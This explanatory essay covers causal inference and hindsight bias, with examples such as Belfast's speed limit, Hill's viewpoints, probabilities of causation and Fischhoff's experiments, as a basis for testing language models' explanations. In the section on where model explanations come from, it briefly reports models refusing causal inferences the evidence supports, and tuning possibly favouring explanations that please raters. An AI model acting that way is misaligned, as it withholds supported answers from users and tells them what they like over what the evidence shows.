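# Testing whether language models separate causal evidence from a plausible story

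## What it takes to say why something happened

A causal explanation of an event names something that made a difference to it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write such explanations whenever a user asks why a company collapsed or why a town's crime rate dropped. Their answers are nearly always fluent, but they may not follow from the evidence, and they may make the event look more inevitable than it was. Testing for either fault requires some idea of what a correct answer would contain, which comes mostly from statistics and partly from psychology.

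### A speed limit and two cities

After a city lowers its speed limit, crashes fall from 100 in the year before the change to 80 in the year after. An easy explanation is that slower drivers have more time to brake, so the new limit prevented 20 crashes. This is a plausible story, meaning an account of causes that fits common beliefs and reads coherently, whether or not the evidence supports it.

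A similar city nearby kept its old limit, and its crashes fell from 100 to 82 over the same period. Something other than a speed limit caused that drop of 18, perhaps a mild winter or more expensive petrol, and it probably affected the first city as well. Subtracting the second city's drop from the first city's leaves a drop of 2 that the new limit might explain. Statisticians call this calculation difference-in-differences. It gives the right answer only if crashes in both cities would have changed by the same amount without the new limit, which nobody can observe. Even if they would have, a yearly count near 80 can easily vary by about 9 by chance, so a difference of 2 is hardly evidence of any effect.

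In February 2016 Belfast introduced a 20 mph limit on 76 central streets. Hunter, Cleland and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention*, compared police records from before and after. Collisions on those streets fell from 88 in 2015 to 75 in 2019 (15%). In an area matched for deprivation, population density and urban character, they fell from 27 to 24 (11%). Relative to that area, the researchers estimated the limit's effect as a ratio of 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.27, so the data are compatible with anything from a cut of about a third to a rise of about a quarter. Average speeds changed by less than 1 mph, which makes it harder to believe that collisions fell because slower cars could brake in time. A writer who wanted the limit to look more effective could have used a different comparison, the neighbouring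 streets that stayed at 30 mph, where collisions rose from 102 to 114, although the new limit may have pushed some traffic onto those streets.

### Why two things can go together

The before-and-after figures show an association, meaning that two things vary together, whatever the reason. A causal claim is the stronger claim that changing one thing would change, or did change, another. Concluding that the speed limit caused the fall merely because the limit came first is the post hoc fallacy, and that conclusion can be wrong for several reasons.

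One is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose voters elect a council that cares about road safety. The council lowers the limit and also rebuilds the worst junctions. Crashes fall because of the junctions, yet the limit and the fall arrive together. (The mild winter is a different problem. It affects crashes but had no influence on the council's decision, so it is a coincidence of timing, and a comparison city exposed to the same weather deals with it.)

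Causation can also run the other way. Across a whole country, cities with low speed limits may have more crashes than average because crashes prompted their councils to lower them. A correlation cannot reveal this reverse causation, because it is the same in both directions. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl remarks that only a few decades earlier, scientists could not write an equation for the obvious fact that "mud does not cause rain".

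Selection concerns how cases end up in one group or the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a workplace example in which people who take up AI tools early tend to be more skilled or more motivated than those who do not, so comparing the two groups overstates the tools' benefit. Cities that volunteer for a lower speed limit may likewise have residents who already drive carefully.

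Regression to the mean is a special case of selection that is easy to miss because it needs no outside factor. Councils tend to act after a bad year. If the first city usually has about 85 crashes and had 100 through bad luck, the count would probably have fallen the next year under any limit. How much this matters depends on how officials choose the sites. *Installation of speed humps and pedestrian-motor vehicle collisions in Toronto, Canada* reports that officials there choose roads for speed humps by criteria such as community support, traffic speed and block length, and not because of high collision counts, so the problem is unlikely to arise. It apparently does arise with cameras at traffic lights. The review *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* found that studies which allowed for regression to the mean tended to report smaller falls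 in right-angle injury crashes than studies which ignored it.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians use the same notation for all these problems. For any case, Y(1) is the result with the supposed cause and Y(0) is the result without it. These are the case's potential outcomes, and the effect of the cause is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). For the first city, Y(1) is 80. Y(0) is the number of crashes the same city would have had in the same year under the old limit. Nobody recorded that number, and the two explanations differ only in the value they give it. Anyone who tells the easy story assumes, without saying so, that Y(0) is 100, the previous year's count, and gets an effect of −20. Anyone who relies on the second city sets Y(0) at 82 and gets an effect of −2.

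Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference* that the potential-outcomes approach treats causal inference as a missing-data problem, because only one potential outcome can be observed in each case. For example, Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* that a stretch of road cannot have a speed camera and lack one at the same time.

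The notation also assumes that "the cause" is one definite thing and that treating one case doesn't affect the others. The first assumption can fail because a speed limit can be introduced with signs or with speed bumps, which are different treatments. Belfast's scheme had only signs and road markings, backed by publicity and policing. The second fails when drivers avoid the slow streets and so change the count on the next street.

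Researchers usually can't measure the effect on a single case, so they estimate the average effect over many cases, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Randomization makes this possible. If a transport ministry drew lots among 200 towns to decide which should lower their speed limits, the result would not depend on past crashes, how carefully people drove or how keen the council was. The two groups of towns would differ only by chance, so researchers could use the average crash count in the towns that kept their limits to estimate the missing average Y(0) for the towns that lowered theirs, though not the Y(0) of any one town.

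Without random assignment, the analyst has to make the groups comparable by other means. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training programme, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose the programme has no effect, and half of 200 job-seekers are highly motivated. Of the motivated, 80 enrol, and 60% find work whether or not they enrol. Of the rest, 20 enrol, and 30% find work either way. Among the 100 people who enrolled, 54 find work, compared with 36 of the 100 who did not. The programme appears to raise employment by 18 percentage points, but comparing enrolled and unenrolled people within each motivation group gives the correct answer, zero. The analyst makes this comparison at each level of the confounder, here motivation, and then averages the differences over the whole population. This works if the analyst has measured every confounder that matters, which the data usually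 cannot confirm.

### Predicting, intervening and looking back

"What causes crashes?" can stand for several questions that call for different evidence. Pearl arranges them in three levels. The first, association, concerns what seeing one thing indicates about another, such as whether cities with low speed limits have fewer crashes. An insurer who only wants to predict claims needs nothing more. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x holds. The second level, intervention, concerns what would happen if somebody changed something, such as if this city lowered its limit. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks that x was set from outside rather than just observed. The third level, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened otherwise. If the city lowered its limit and had 80 crashes, how many would it have had with the old limit? On Pearl's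 account, information from one level is never enough to answer a question at a higher one. Sales records alone don't show a shop what would happen if it doubled the price. A drug trial doesn't show how the patients who took the drug would have fared without it, because the experimenter can't rerun the trial on the same patients.

A case that Wang and colleagues take from the literature shows that the second and third levels can give different answers. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss. You say heads and lose. As an intervention, saying heads instead of tails has no effect, because either call wins half the time. But given that you said heads and lost, the counterfactual is that tails would have won, so your call cost you $10,000.

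Not everyone accepts that the levels are cleanly separate. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that the definition of an intervention itself involves counterfactual reasoning, and *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) raises a similar doubt using formal logic. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), the statisticians Dawid and Musio hold that counterfactuals are unnecessary for studying the effects of an intervention but necessary for asking what caused an outcome that has already occurred. The dispute matters less for testing explanations than it might seem, since all sides agree that "what will this do?" and "was this the reason?" are different questions.

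In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. Dawid and Musio recount that the women had to establish both that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it caused diabetes in the individual women (specific, or single-event, causation). The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg, and would consider it only at 80 mg. In the two cases chosen for closer study, it found that the plaintiffs could not establish the specific claim.

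In the specific claim, neither event is in doubt. A woman took the drug, and she developed diabetes. But the drug may not have caused the diabetes, since some women develop it without the drug. Epidemiologists have checklists for general claims, the best known being Austin Bradford Hill's viewpoints, and a formula can put bounds on the probability that an exposure caused a single case. Still, evidence for a general claim does not by itself establish a specific one. Most "why" questions that people ask a chatbot are about specific events, such as one bankruptcy or one election.

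### Where a language model's explanations might come from

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in passages from a vast collection of writing, adjusting it slightly each time towards what the writer actually put. They then tune it to satisfy users, largely by having people or other models rate its answers and reinforcing the kinds that score well. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass a check. No such check is available for an explanation of a real event, because nobody has a record of Y(0), the outcome without the supposed cause. The model has instead been trained on an enormous number of examples of how people write about events, usually after learning how they ended and usually with causes attached. Raters may also prefer an answer that explains the event to one that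 declines to. A model built this way could therefore give causal accounts that follow writers' habits and readers' tastes more closely than they follow the evidence.

The support for this hypothesis is so far indirect. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) surveys studies in which models from the GPT series tended to report causal links between events where none existed. One possible explanation it gives is that text marks causal relations with phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore", while writers seldom describe two unrelated events. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022), reviewers rated 1,170 non-randomized studies from leading journals. They judged that the sentence linking exposure to outcome moderately or strongly implied causation in about 52% of abstracts, and that the recommendations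 for action implied more causation than that sentence did in 44.5% of articles. A model that faithfully imitates medical prose would also drift from association to causation.

Other findings fit less well. Zhao and colleagues also describe models in the Qwen series that often refuse to infer a causal relation, citing insufficient information, when the text contains enough evidence for one. They suspect that tuning made these models more conservative. A simple account in which models accept plausible stories too readily does not predict this excessive doubt. The training text also includes statistics textbooks and reports of trials, from which a model could learn to reason about evidence properly. If the hypothesis is right, models should do well when the familiar story and the evidence agree and badly when they conflict, which researchers can test by constructing cases of conflict.

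### Two errors that come apart

A model that credits the speed limit with the whole drop of 20 crashes mistakes association for causation. Accepting a causal claim that the given evidence does not support is a false endorsement. A model that calls the fall to 80 inevitable makes a different mistake, hindsight bias, which is also common to people. This is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely, foreseeable or inevitable once it is known, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in experiments in the 1970s. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* distinguishes the sense that an outcome was inevitable, which is only one part of the bias, from the sense of having known it all along and from distorted memory of one's own earlier forecast.

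The coin toss shows that either error can occur without the other. "You lost because you said heads" is a correct causal statement, since tails would have won. "You were always going to lose" is false, because the chance was one in two. An answer that includes both statements is right about the cause but wrong that the loss was inevitable. An answer that blames your unlucky shirt but grants that the coin could have landed either way is wrong about the cause but right about the odds. Similarly, an answer about the city could credit the limit with far too much while allowing that the year might easily have turned out worse, or attribute only 2 crashes to the limit while insisting that a total of 80 was certain from the start.

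The two errors also need different tests. To catch a false endorsement, a tester can supply figures whose correct interpretation is known, as with the invented job-seekers, and see whether the model accepts the causal claim. A single answer rarely reveals overstated inevitability. If a model says the city had an 80% chance of improving, that may have been a fair estimate even before the outcome was known. The tester has to ask for the same judgement twice, once after disclosing the outcome and once in a foresight condition, where the model does not know the outcome, and compare the answers.

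## Standards for judging a causal claim

A tester who marks a model's answer as a false endorsement needs a standard for what would have supported the claim. The best-known guide comes from Austin Bradford Hill, an English statistician who, with Richard Doll, helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer. In a January 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, Hill asked when doctors may conclude that an observed association is causal, and offered nine "viewpoints" from which to study the association before doing so.

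### Hill's nine viewpoints

Smoking and lung cancer can illustrate all nine, although Hill himself used other diseases for temporality, plausibility and analogy.

1. Strength: a large association is harder to explain away than a small one. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and a hidden factor behind so large a gap should have been easy to find.
2. Consistency: an association carries more weight when different researchers find it in different places and by different methods. A committee advising the US Surgeon General found the link in 29 studies that looked back at patients' habits and 7 that recorded habits first and waited for deaths.
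3. Specificity: a claim gains support when the supposed cause goes with a particular outcome and not with every outcome. Even if smokers' death rates from other causes were 10 to 50% higher than other people's, their rate from lung cancer was 900 to 1,000% higher.
4. Temporality: the cause must come before the effect. In the 7 studies that recorded habits first, the smoking came before the deaths.
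5. Biological gradient: more of the cause should usually go with more of the outcome. Among doctors, yearly lung cancer deaths per 1,000 rose from 0.07 in non-smokers to 0.57 at 1–14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15–24 and 2.27 at 25 or more.
6. Plausibility: it helps if existing knowledge offers a way for the cause to act. Smokers draw smoke into the organ where the cancer grows.
7. Coherence: the claim should not seriously conflict with established facts about the disease. Smoking and lung cancer had both become more common over the previous generation, and lung cancer killed more men than women, as one would expect if men smoked more.
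8. Experiment: when somebody removes the cause, the outcome should become rarer. Hill's examples include people giving up cigarettes, though he quotes no figures for them.
9. Analogy: a claim is easier to accept if something similar is already known to have a similar effect. Soot, which also comes from burning, gave chimney sweeps cancer of the scrotum.

### Why the list is not a checklist

Hill did not believe in "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" for causation. None of his nine viewpoints could settle the matter, and none was indispensable. They could help answer the more basic question of whether any other explanation fits the facts as well or better. He also separated the strength of the evidence from the decision to act on it. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since a mistake would do little harm, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people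 give up cigarettes.

Researchers turned Hill's list of viewpoints into a checklist anyway. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* (2019) gives one point for each viewpoint and counts a total of seven or more as high confidence. An association can reach seven without experimental evidence, because an analogy counts as much as an experiment. In *The physical activity paradox and all-cause mortality* (2026), two assessors rate each viewpoint as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Phillips and Goodman complain in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* (2004) that users of the checklist have no method for scoring the viewpoints or reaching an overall conclusion. They knew of no study that had tested whether conclusions drawn from such criteria are more reliable than others.

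Other critics object to the viewpoints themselves. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, point out that Down syndrome is strongly associated with birth rank, and that the risk rises steadily from first-born to later-born children. Birth rank is not the cause, though. Mothers are older when they have later children, and the mother's age accounts for the pattern, so a claim can do well on both strength and gradient and still be false. Conversely, passive smoking is only weakly associated with lung cancer, yet few people doubt that it is a cause. An experiment can also appear to confirm a false claim. Someone who believes that swamp gas causes malaria can drain some swamps and see the malaria rate fall as predicted. The rate falls because draining a swamp also gets rid of the mosquitoes.

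*The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* (Höfler, 2005) argues that Hill failed to recognize temporality as the one necessary condition, since nothing can cause an event that has already happened. *Causality analysis of toxicological mechanisms in networked systems* (2026) argues that Hill's viewpoints suit a single agent with a direct effect better than a network of causes with feedback. This limitation probably applies to a bankruptcy or an election at least as much as to a cell.

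### Potential outcomes, causal diagrams and GRADE

Hill declined to define "cause". Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, define it using potential outcomes. They interpret most of Hill's viewpoints as indirect ways of checking whether the unexposed group fairly represents what would have happened to the exposed group without the exposure. They also use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and GRADE, a system that medical reviewers use to rate the certainty of a body of evidence.

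The running example is the claim that drinking alcohol brings on active tuberculosis. In the causal diagram, overcrowded housing is a confounder, with arrows to both drinking and tuberculosis. The diagram shows why a dose-response gradient is weaker evidence than Hill thought. If heavier drinkers live in more crowded homes, tuberculosis will increase with drinking even if alcohol has no effect on the disease.

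The diagram also suggests a better use for specificity. Overcrowding spreads head lice, but alcohol does not. If drinkers still have more lice than other people after researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has failed, so the tuberculosis result is suspect. Researchers call an outcome used this way a negative control.

Consistency helps only if the studies do not share a flaw. In an example from Hill, researchers ask patients in hospital for ulcer surgery and patients in for a hernia repair about recent domestic crises. A man whose wife has just left him can put off a hernia repair, but a perforated ulcer must be treated at once. The hernia patients will therefore report fewer crises however often anyone repeats the study. In Shimonovich and colleagues' reworking, experiment is the strongest criterion, because random assignment makes the groups comparable by design. They found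 little use for coherence and analogy.

GRADE puts similar judgements into practice. Reviewers start randomized trials at high certainty and other studies at low, then raise the rating for a large effect or a dose-response gradient and lower it for unexplained disagreement between studies. They do not raise it for plausibility in Hill's sense. *The GRADE approach and Bradford Hill's criteria for causation* (Schünemann, Hill and colleagues, 2010) explains that this is partly because "researchers will always think of an explanation once an association is observed".

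### What a good story can satisfy by itself

That remark points to a division within Hill's list that matters for testing language models. A writer can satisfy three of the criteria, plausibility, coherence and analogy, without looking at any data on the outcome. Suppose a city lowers its speed limit. If crashes fall, the writer can say that drivers had more time to brake. If crashes rise, the writer can say that frustrated drivers overtook more, or watched the speedometer instead of the road. Both explanations agree with common knowledge, and a well-read writer could find a precedent for either. When the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, the explanation gives no reason to believe that the proposed cause produced the result.

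Strength, gradient, consistency and experiment all require measurements that could have contradicted the causal claim. Specificity also requires data, on outcomes the cause should not affect. Temporality requires only dates, and almost any story meets it because stories usually put causes before effects. Inferring causation from that order alone is the post hoc fallacy.

The division is not exact. Hill's own case for coherence included two kinds of data, changes in the bronchial lining of smokers and substances in cigarette smoke that caused skin cancer in laboratory animals. Coherence becomes a real test when the writer looks for facts that would count against the claim. Plausibility carries more weight if the writer commits to the explanation in advance. Höfler, citing the statisticians Cox and Wermuth, notes that a relation predicted beforehand is much more convincing than one explained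 afterwards. He also asks whether researchers who find that an association agrees with existing knowledge would have given the association less weight, relative to that knowledge, if the two had disagreed.

Language models are trained on descriptions of a vast number of mechanisms and precedents, so they can probably produce one to link nearly any two events. They can just as easily write that "studies consistently show" a link, but a tester can check that claim against the studies in the prompt and mark it wrong. An explanation that starts with "this makes sense because" is much harder to mark wrong when the reason it gives is true in general but irrelevant to the case.

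### When a mechanism counts as evidence

A serious objection to downgrading plausibility in this way is that a known mechanism is itself evidence. Hill seems to have thought so. *Protocol*, a 2025 plan for reviewing the evidence on face masks, recounts that he led the first randomized trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis and did not treat its positive result as enough to establish that the drug worked. Knowledge of how bacteria become resistant to such drugs counted against that conclusion.

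The objection is right about mechanisms that somebody has observed. Rothman and Greenland note that even the most detailed laboratory study of a mechanism yields only associations, on a finer scale, and that its strength comes from the experimenter's control. An observed mechanism should therefore be weighed as additional data, while a mechanism that a writer has merely thought of is a hypothesis. In 1861, before anyone knew that body lice carry typhus, one author called it ridiculous to attribute the disease to the vermin on the bodies of the sick.

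A real mechanism may also be too weak to matter in a particular case, as shorter braking distances probably were in Belfast, where drivers hardly slowed down. Strong data can support a causal claim even when no mechanism is known. Hill describes about a thousand workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave hazard.

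Bayes' rule shows how much weight each kind of evidence should get:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the data if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing them if it is false. Suppose background knowledge gives a plausible claim an 80% chance of being true (odds of 4 to 1) and an implausible one a 5% chance (1 to 19). If a small survey then favours each claim with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds of each double. The plausible claim rises to 8 to 1, or 89%, and the implausible one to 2 to 19, or about 10%. With data this weak, prior plausibility should largely decide what to believe.

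Now suppose that researchers run randomized trials which give a positive result 90% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18, and a negative one has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The plausible claim fails two trials and the implausible one passes two:

- plausible claim: 4 × 0.105 × 0.105 ≈ 0.044, a probability of about 4%
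- implausible claim: (1/19) × 18 × 18 ≈ 17, a probability of about 94%

The ranking has reversed. In fact it reverses after a single trial of each claim, at about 30% and 49%. (The second trial counts in full only if it does not share a flaw with the first.)

The prior has to come from what people knew before the result, not from how convincing the explanation sounds. Suppose a fluent writer can find a persuasive mechanism for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Finding one then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so by Bayes' rule it raises the probability of a claim from 50% to about 51%. Rothman and Greenland credit the Bayesian approach with making analysts state their prior beliefs openly, but they deny that it makes plausibility an objective criterion. Two people can still start from different priors, and data cannot change a prior of exactly 0 or 1.

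### From "it raises the risk" to "it caused this case"

The discussion so far has covered general claims, but a causal claim can also be about a single case. Suppose that 30% of people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 20% of unexposed people, and that there is no confounding. The chemical then raises the risk of illness by half. If one exposed person falls ill, did the chemical cause that person's illness?

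In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) study the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. For an exposure X and an illness Y, it is written P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), where 1 means "yes", 0 means "no", and Y(0) is the value Y would have had without the exposure.

To derive it, divide people by what would happen to them with and without the exposure. Let *a* be the share who fall ill either way, *b* the share who fall ill only if exposed, and *c* the share who fall ill only if unexposed, because the exposure would protect them. Everyone else stays well either way. Without confounding, the exposed and unexposed groups contain the same mix, so

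- risk among the exposed: *a* + *b* = 0.30
- risk among the unexposed: *a* + *c* = 0.20

Subtracting gives *b* − *c* = 0.10, or *b* = 0.10 + *c*. The probability of necessity is the share of exposed, ill people who would not have become ill without the exposure. It equals *b*/(*a* + *b*), or (0.10 + *c*)/0.30. Since *c* cannot be negative, the probability is at least 0.10/0.30, or one third. It is exactly one third if the exposure never prevents the illness, because *c* is then zero. But *c* could be as large as 0.20, which would make the probability 1.

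In a group of 1,000 exposed people, 300 fall ill. If the chemical never protects anyone, 200 of them would have fallen ill anyway. Someone who tells each patient "the chemical caused your illness" will then be wrong two times out of three. If the chemical does protect some people, that statement could be right more often, possibly every time. The two risks don't show whether it protects anyone, so telling the patients that the chemical probably was not responsible would also be a mistake, because it expresses too much doubt. The figures support a probability of at least one in three that the chemical caused a given patient's illness, and exactly one in three if it never protects anyone.

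The lower bound equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. It exceeds 50% when the relative risk exceeds 2, a threshold courts have often used to decide whether an exposure "more probably than not" caused a plaintiff's illness. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) cites California litigation over silicone breast implants in which the court required a doubling of the risk.

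Meeting the threshold is good evidence of causation if there is no confounding, but missing it is only weak evidence against causation. In an example that Zhang and colleagues construct, a treatment lowers the overall risk from 45% to 25%. It raises the risk from 10% to 40% in one half of the population and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. Among treated people in the first half, at least 30 of every 40 cases would not have occurred without the treatment. Four fifths of all cases among treated people occur in that half, so the treatment caused at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of all such cases, even though it lowers the risk on average.

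Confounding can change the answer even more. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it, so the simple formula puts the probability of necessity at 12.5% or more. Outside the trial, half the patients chose the drug, and 2 per 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 per 1,000 of those who refused it. The trial implies that 14 per 1,000 of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. Because the refusers are half of all patients, their deaths alone make up that 14 per 1,000, so none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug therefore caused every death among them, and the probability of necessity is 100%. Real data would rarely be this tidy, but the example shows that a drug with a small average effect can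 still have caused a particular patient's death.

The formula can be applied to Hill's figures for doctors, which show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. If the yearly death rates are treated as risks and there is no confounding, the probability that a lung cancer death in the heaviest-smoking group would not have occurred without smoking is at least 1 − 0.07/2.27, or about 97%. For coronary thrombosis, where smokers' death rate was at most twice that of non-smokers, the lower bound is 50% or less. The heaviest smokers had only about a 0.2% chance of dying of lung cancer in a given year, so a cause can be almost certainly necessary for a death that was unlikely. Establishing the cause of an event therefore does not show that the event was inevitable.

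The shares of responsibility assigned to different causes also don't have to add up to 100%. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which appears in certain strains of fowl fed on yellow corn. A farmer who feeds several strains the same yellow corn will call the trait genetic, while one who feeds a single susceptible strain different kinds of corn will blame the diet. The trait requires both the genes and the corn, so each is necessary in every case. Similarly, a company's failure may not divide into 60% due to its debts and 40% due to its management.

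For most events that people ask a chatbot about, nobody has figures for the risk with and without the supposed cause, such as 0.30 and 0.20. An explanation can still include an estimate of what would probably have happened without that cause, and the basis for that estimate.

### Questions to put to an explanation

The table restates each standard as a question a tester can ask about a model's answer. The last two rows cover Hill's basic question and the probability of necessity.

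| Standard | Question | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the outcome with the supposed cause than without it? | Two rates, with their uncertainty |
| Consistency | Have researchers found the same association by methods with different weaknesses? | Named studies that do not share one flaw |
| Specificity | Did outcomes that the cause could not affect stay the same? | A negative control |
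| Temporality | Did the cause come first, and was the outcome already changing before it? | Dates, and the earlier trend |
| Gradient | Does more of the cause go with more of the outcome, and could a confounder rise in step with it? | Outcomes at several levels of the cause |
| Plausibility | Has anyone observed the mechanism, and would an equally good story fit the opposite result? | Measurements of the steps in between |
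| Coherence | Which known facts count against the claim? | The awkward facts, with a reply to each |
| Experiment | Has anyone changed the cause, preferably at random, and seen the outcome change? | A trial, or a change that had nothing to do with past outcomes |
| Analogy | In which similar cases did the outcome not follow? | Comparable cases chosen before looking at their outcomes |
| Rival explanations | What else would produce the same facts? | Evidence that favours one explanation over another |
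| Necessity in this case | How likely was the outcome without this cause? | A probability or a range, with the assumptions behind it |

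## How knowing the outcome changes human explanations

People who explain an event usually know how it ended before they start looking for causes. Knowing the ending may lead them to overestimate how likely it was and misjudge which facts mattered. Psychologists have measured both effects using methods that testers can adapt for language models.

### One war with four endings

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in November 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raiding tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on plains.

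One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating what had really happened, and each was given a different one of the four possible outcomes. The British won, so three of these four groups received false information. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage.

| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told that this outcome occurred |
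|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Fischhoff called this effect "creeping determinism". Only 2.1% of the students who learned an outcome gave it a probability of 100%, so most still thought that events could have gone differently.

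The outcome students were told also changed which facts seemed relevant to them. They read that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students told of a British victory rated this fact 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 among those told no outcome.

In a second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome but had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who had not known. The effect almost disappeared for the Gurkha war. Students told of a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% in the uninformed group, and the only explanation Fischhoff could suggest was sampling error. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of others who had not known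 the outcome, and the shift was 8.7 points.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues replicated it with 890 participants in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021). FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public atlas of replications, gives their average effect as 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 73% of people who know an outcome will rate it above the uninformed average. The same team repeated a related experiment on judgments about the future with 608 participants and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

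However, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a pooled effect of only 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also titled *Hindsight Bias*, reported that more than 800 papers feature the bias, so the wider finding does not depend on this one experiment. But the size of the effect varies, and a tester can't assume that any particular story will produce a large one.

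### Remembered forecasts and imagined ones

Fischhoff's experiments use what Roese and Vohs call the hypothetical design. Separate groups judge the same case, some knowing the outcome and some not, and those who know it try to answer as if they did not. In the memory design, each person makes a forecast, learns the outcome and later tries to recall the forecast. The hypothetical design is easier to use with a language model, because a tester can ask for the two judgments in separate conversations.

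*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) applied the memory design to predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, Israeli students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce their original estimates, and then to say which outcomes they believed had occurred.

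About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had occurred. The share was 67% when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weaker for outcomes they believed had not occurred, where 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be due to chance.

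These errors made the past look less surprising. Students believed that 10% of the outcomes they had originally given no chance had occurred. Hardly any of the outcomes they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had occurred. Fischhoff and Beyth thought this might stop people from learning, because a forecaster who forgets being surprised has little reason to change methods.

A distorted memory is only one of three components that Roese and Vohs distinguish:

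- Memory distortion ("I said it would happen") is the gap between a recorded forecast and the later recollection of it.
- Inevitability ("It had to happen") is a belief about the world. Researchers can measure it by asking whether people agree that no other outcome was possible under the circumstances.
- Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about one's own knowledge or ability. An investor might say that a share's performance was easy to predict at the time of purchase.

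Roese and Vohs arrange these as levels, each building on the one before, though they admit the evidence for this is sparse. In *I knew it all along* (2018), a dissertation on hindsight bias, Von der Beck disagrees about the first step. A voter can remember an election forecast perfectly and still be convinced afterwards that the result was inevitable. Inevitability matters most for explanations of events because it concerns the event rather than the person explaining it.

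### Why a good explanation makes an outcome look inevitable

Fischhoff suspected that people fit an outcome into what they already know so naturally that they don't notice doing it. They may also reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the other ways events could have gone, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turns.

The psychologists Nestler, Blank and von Collani proposed causal model theory in 2008. According to von der Beck's summary of the theory, people who learn of an event look for earlier events that could have caused it. They mostly look for events that fit the outcome, and give those more weight than events that do not fit. They then use this one-sided causal account to judge how likely the outcome was.

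If this is right, the bias should depend on whether people can find an explanation. Roese and Vohs report that surprising outcomes increase hindsight bias only when people find a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise. In several experiments, people who had to give two reasons for an outcome also showed more bias than people who had to give ten, apparently because they mistook the ease of thinking of two reasons for a sign that the outcome was likely.

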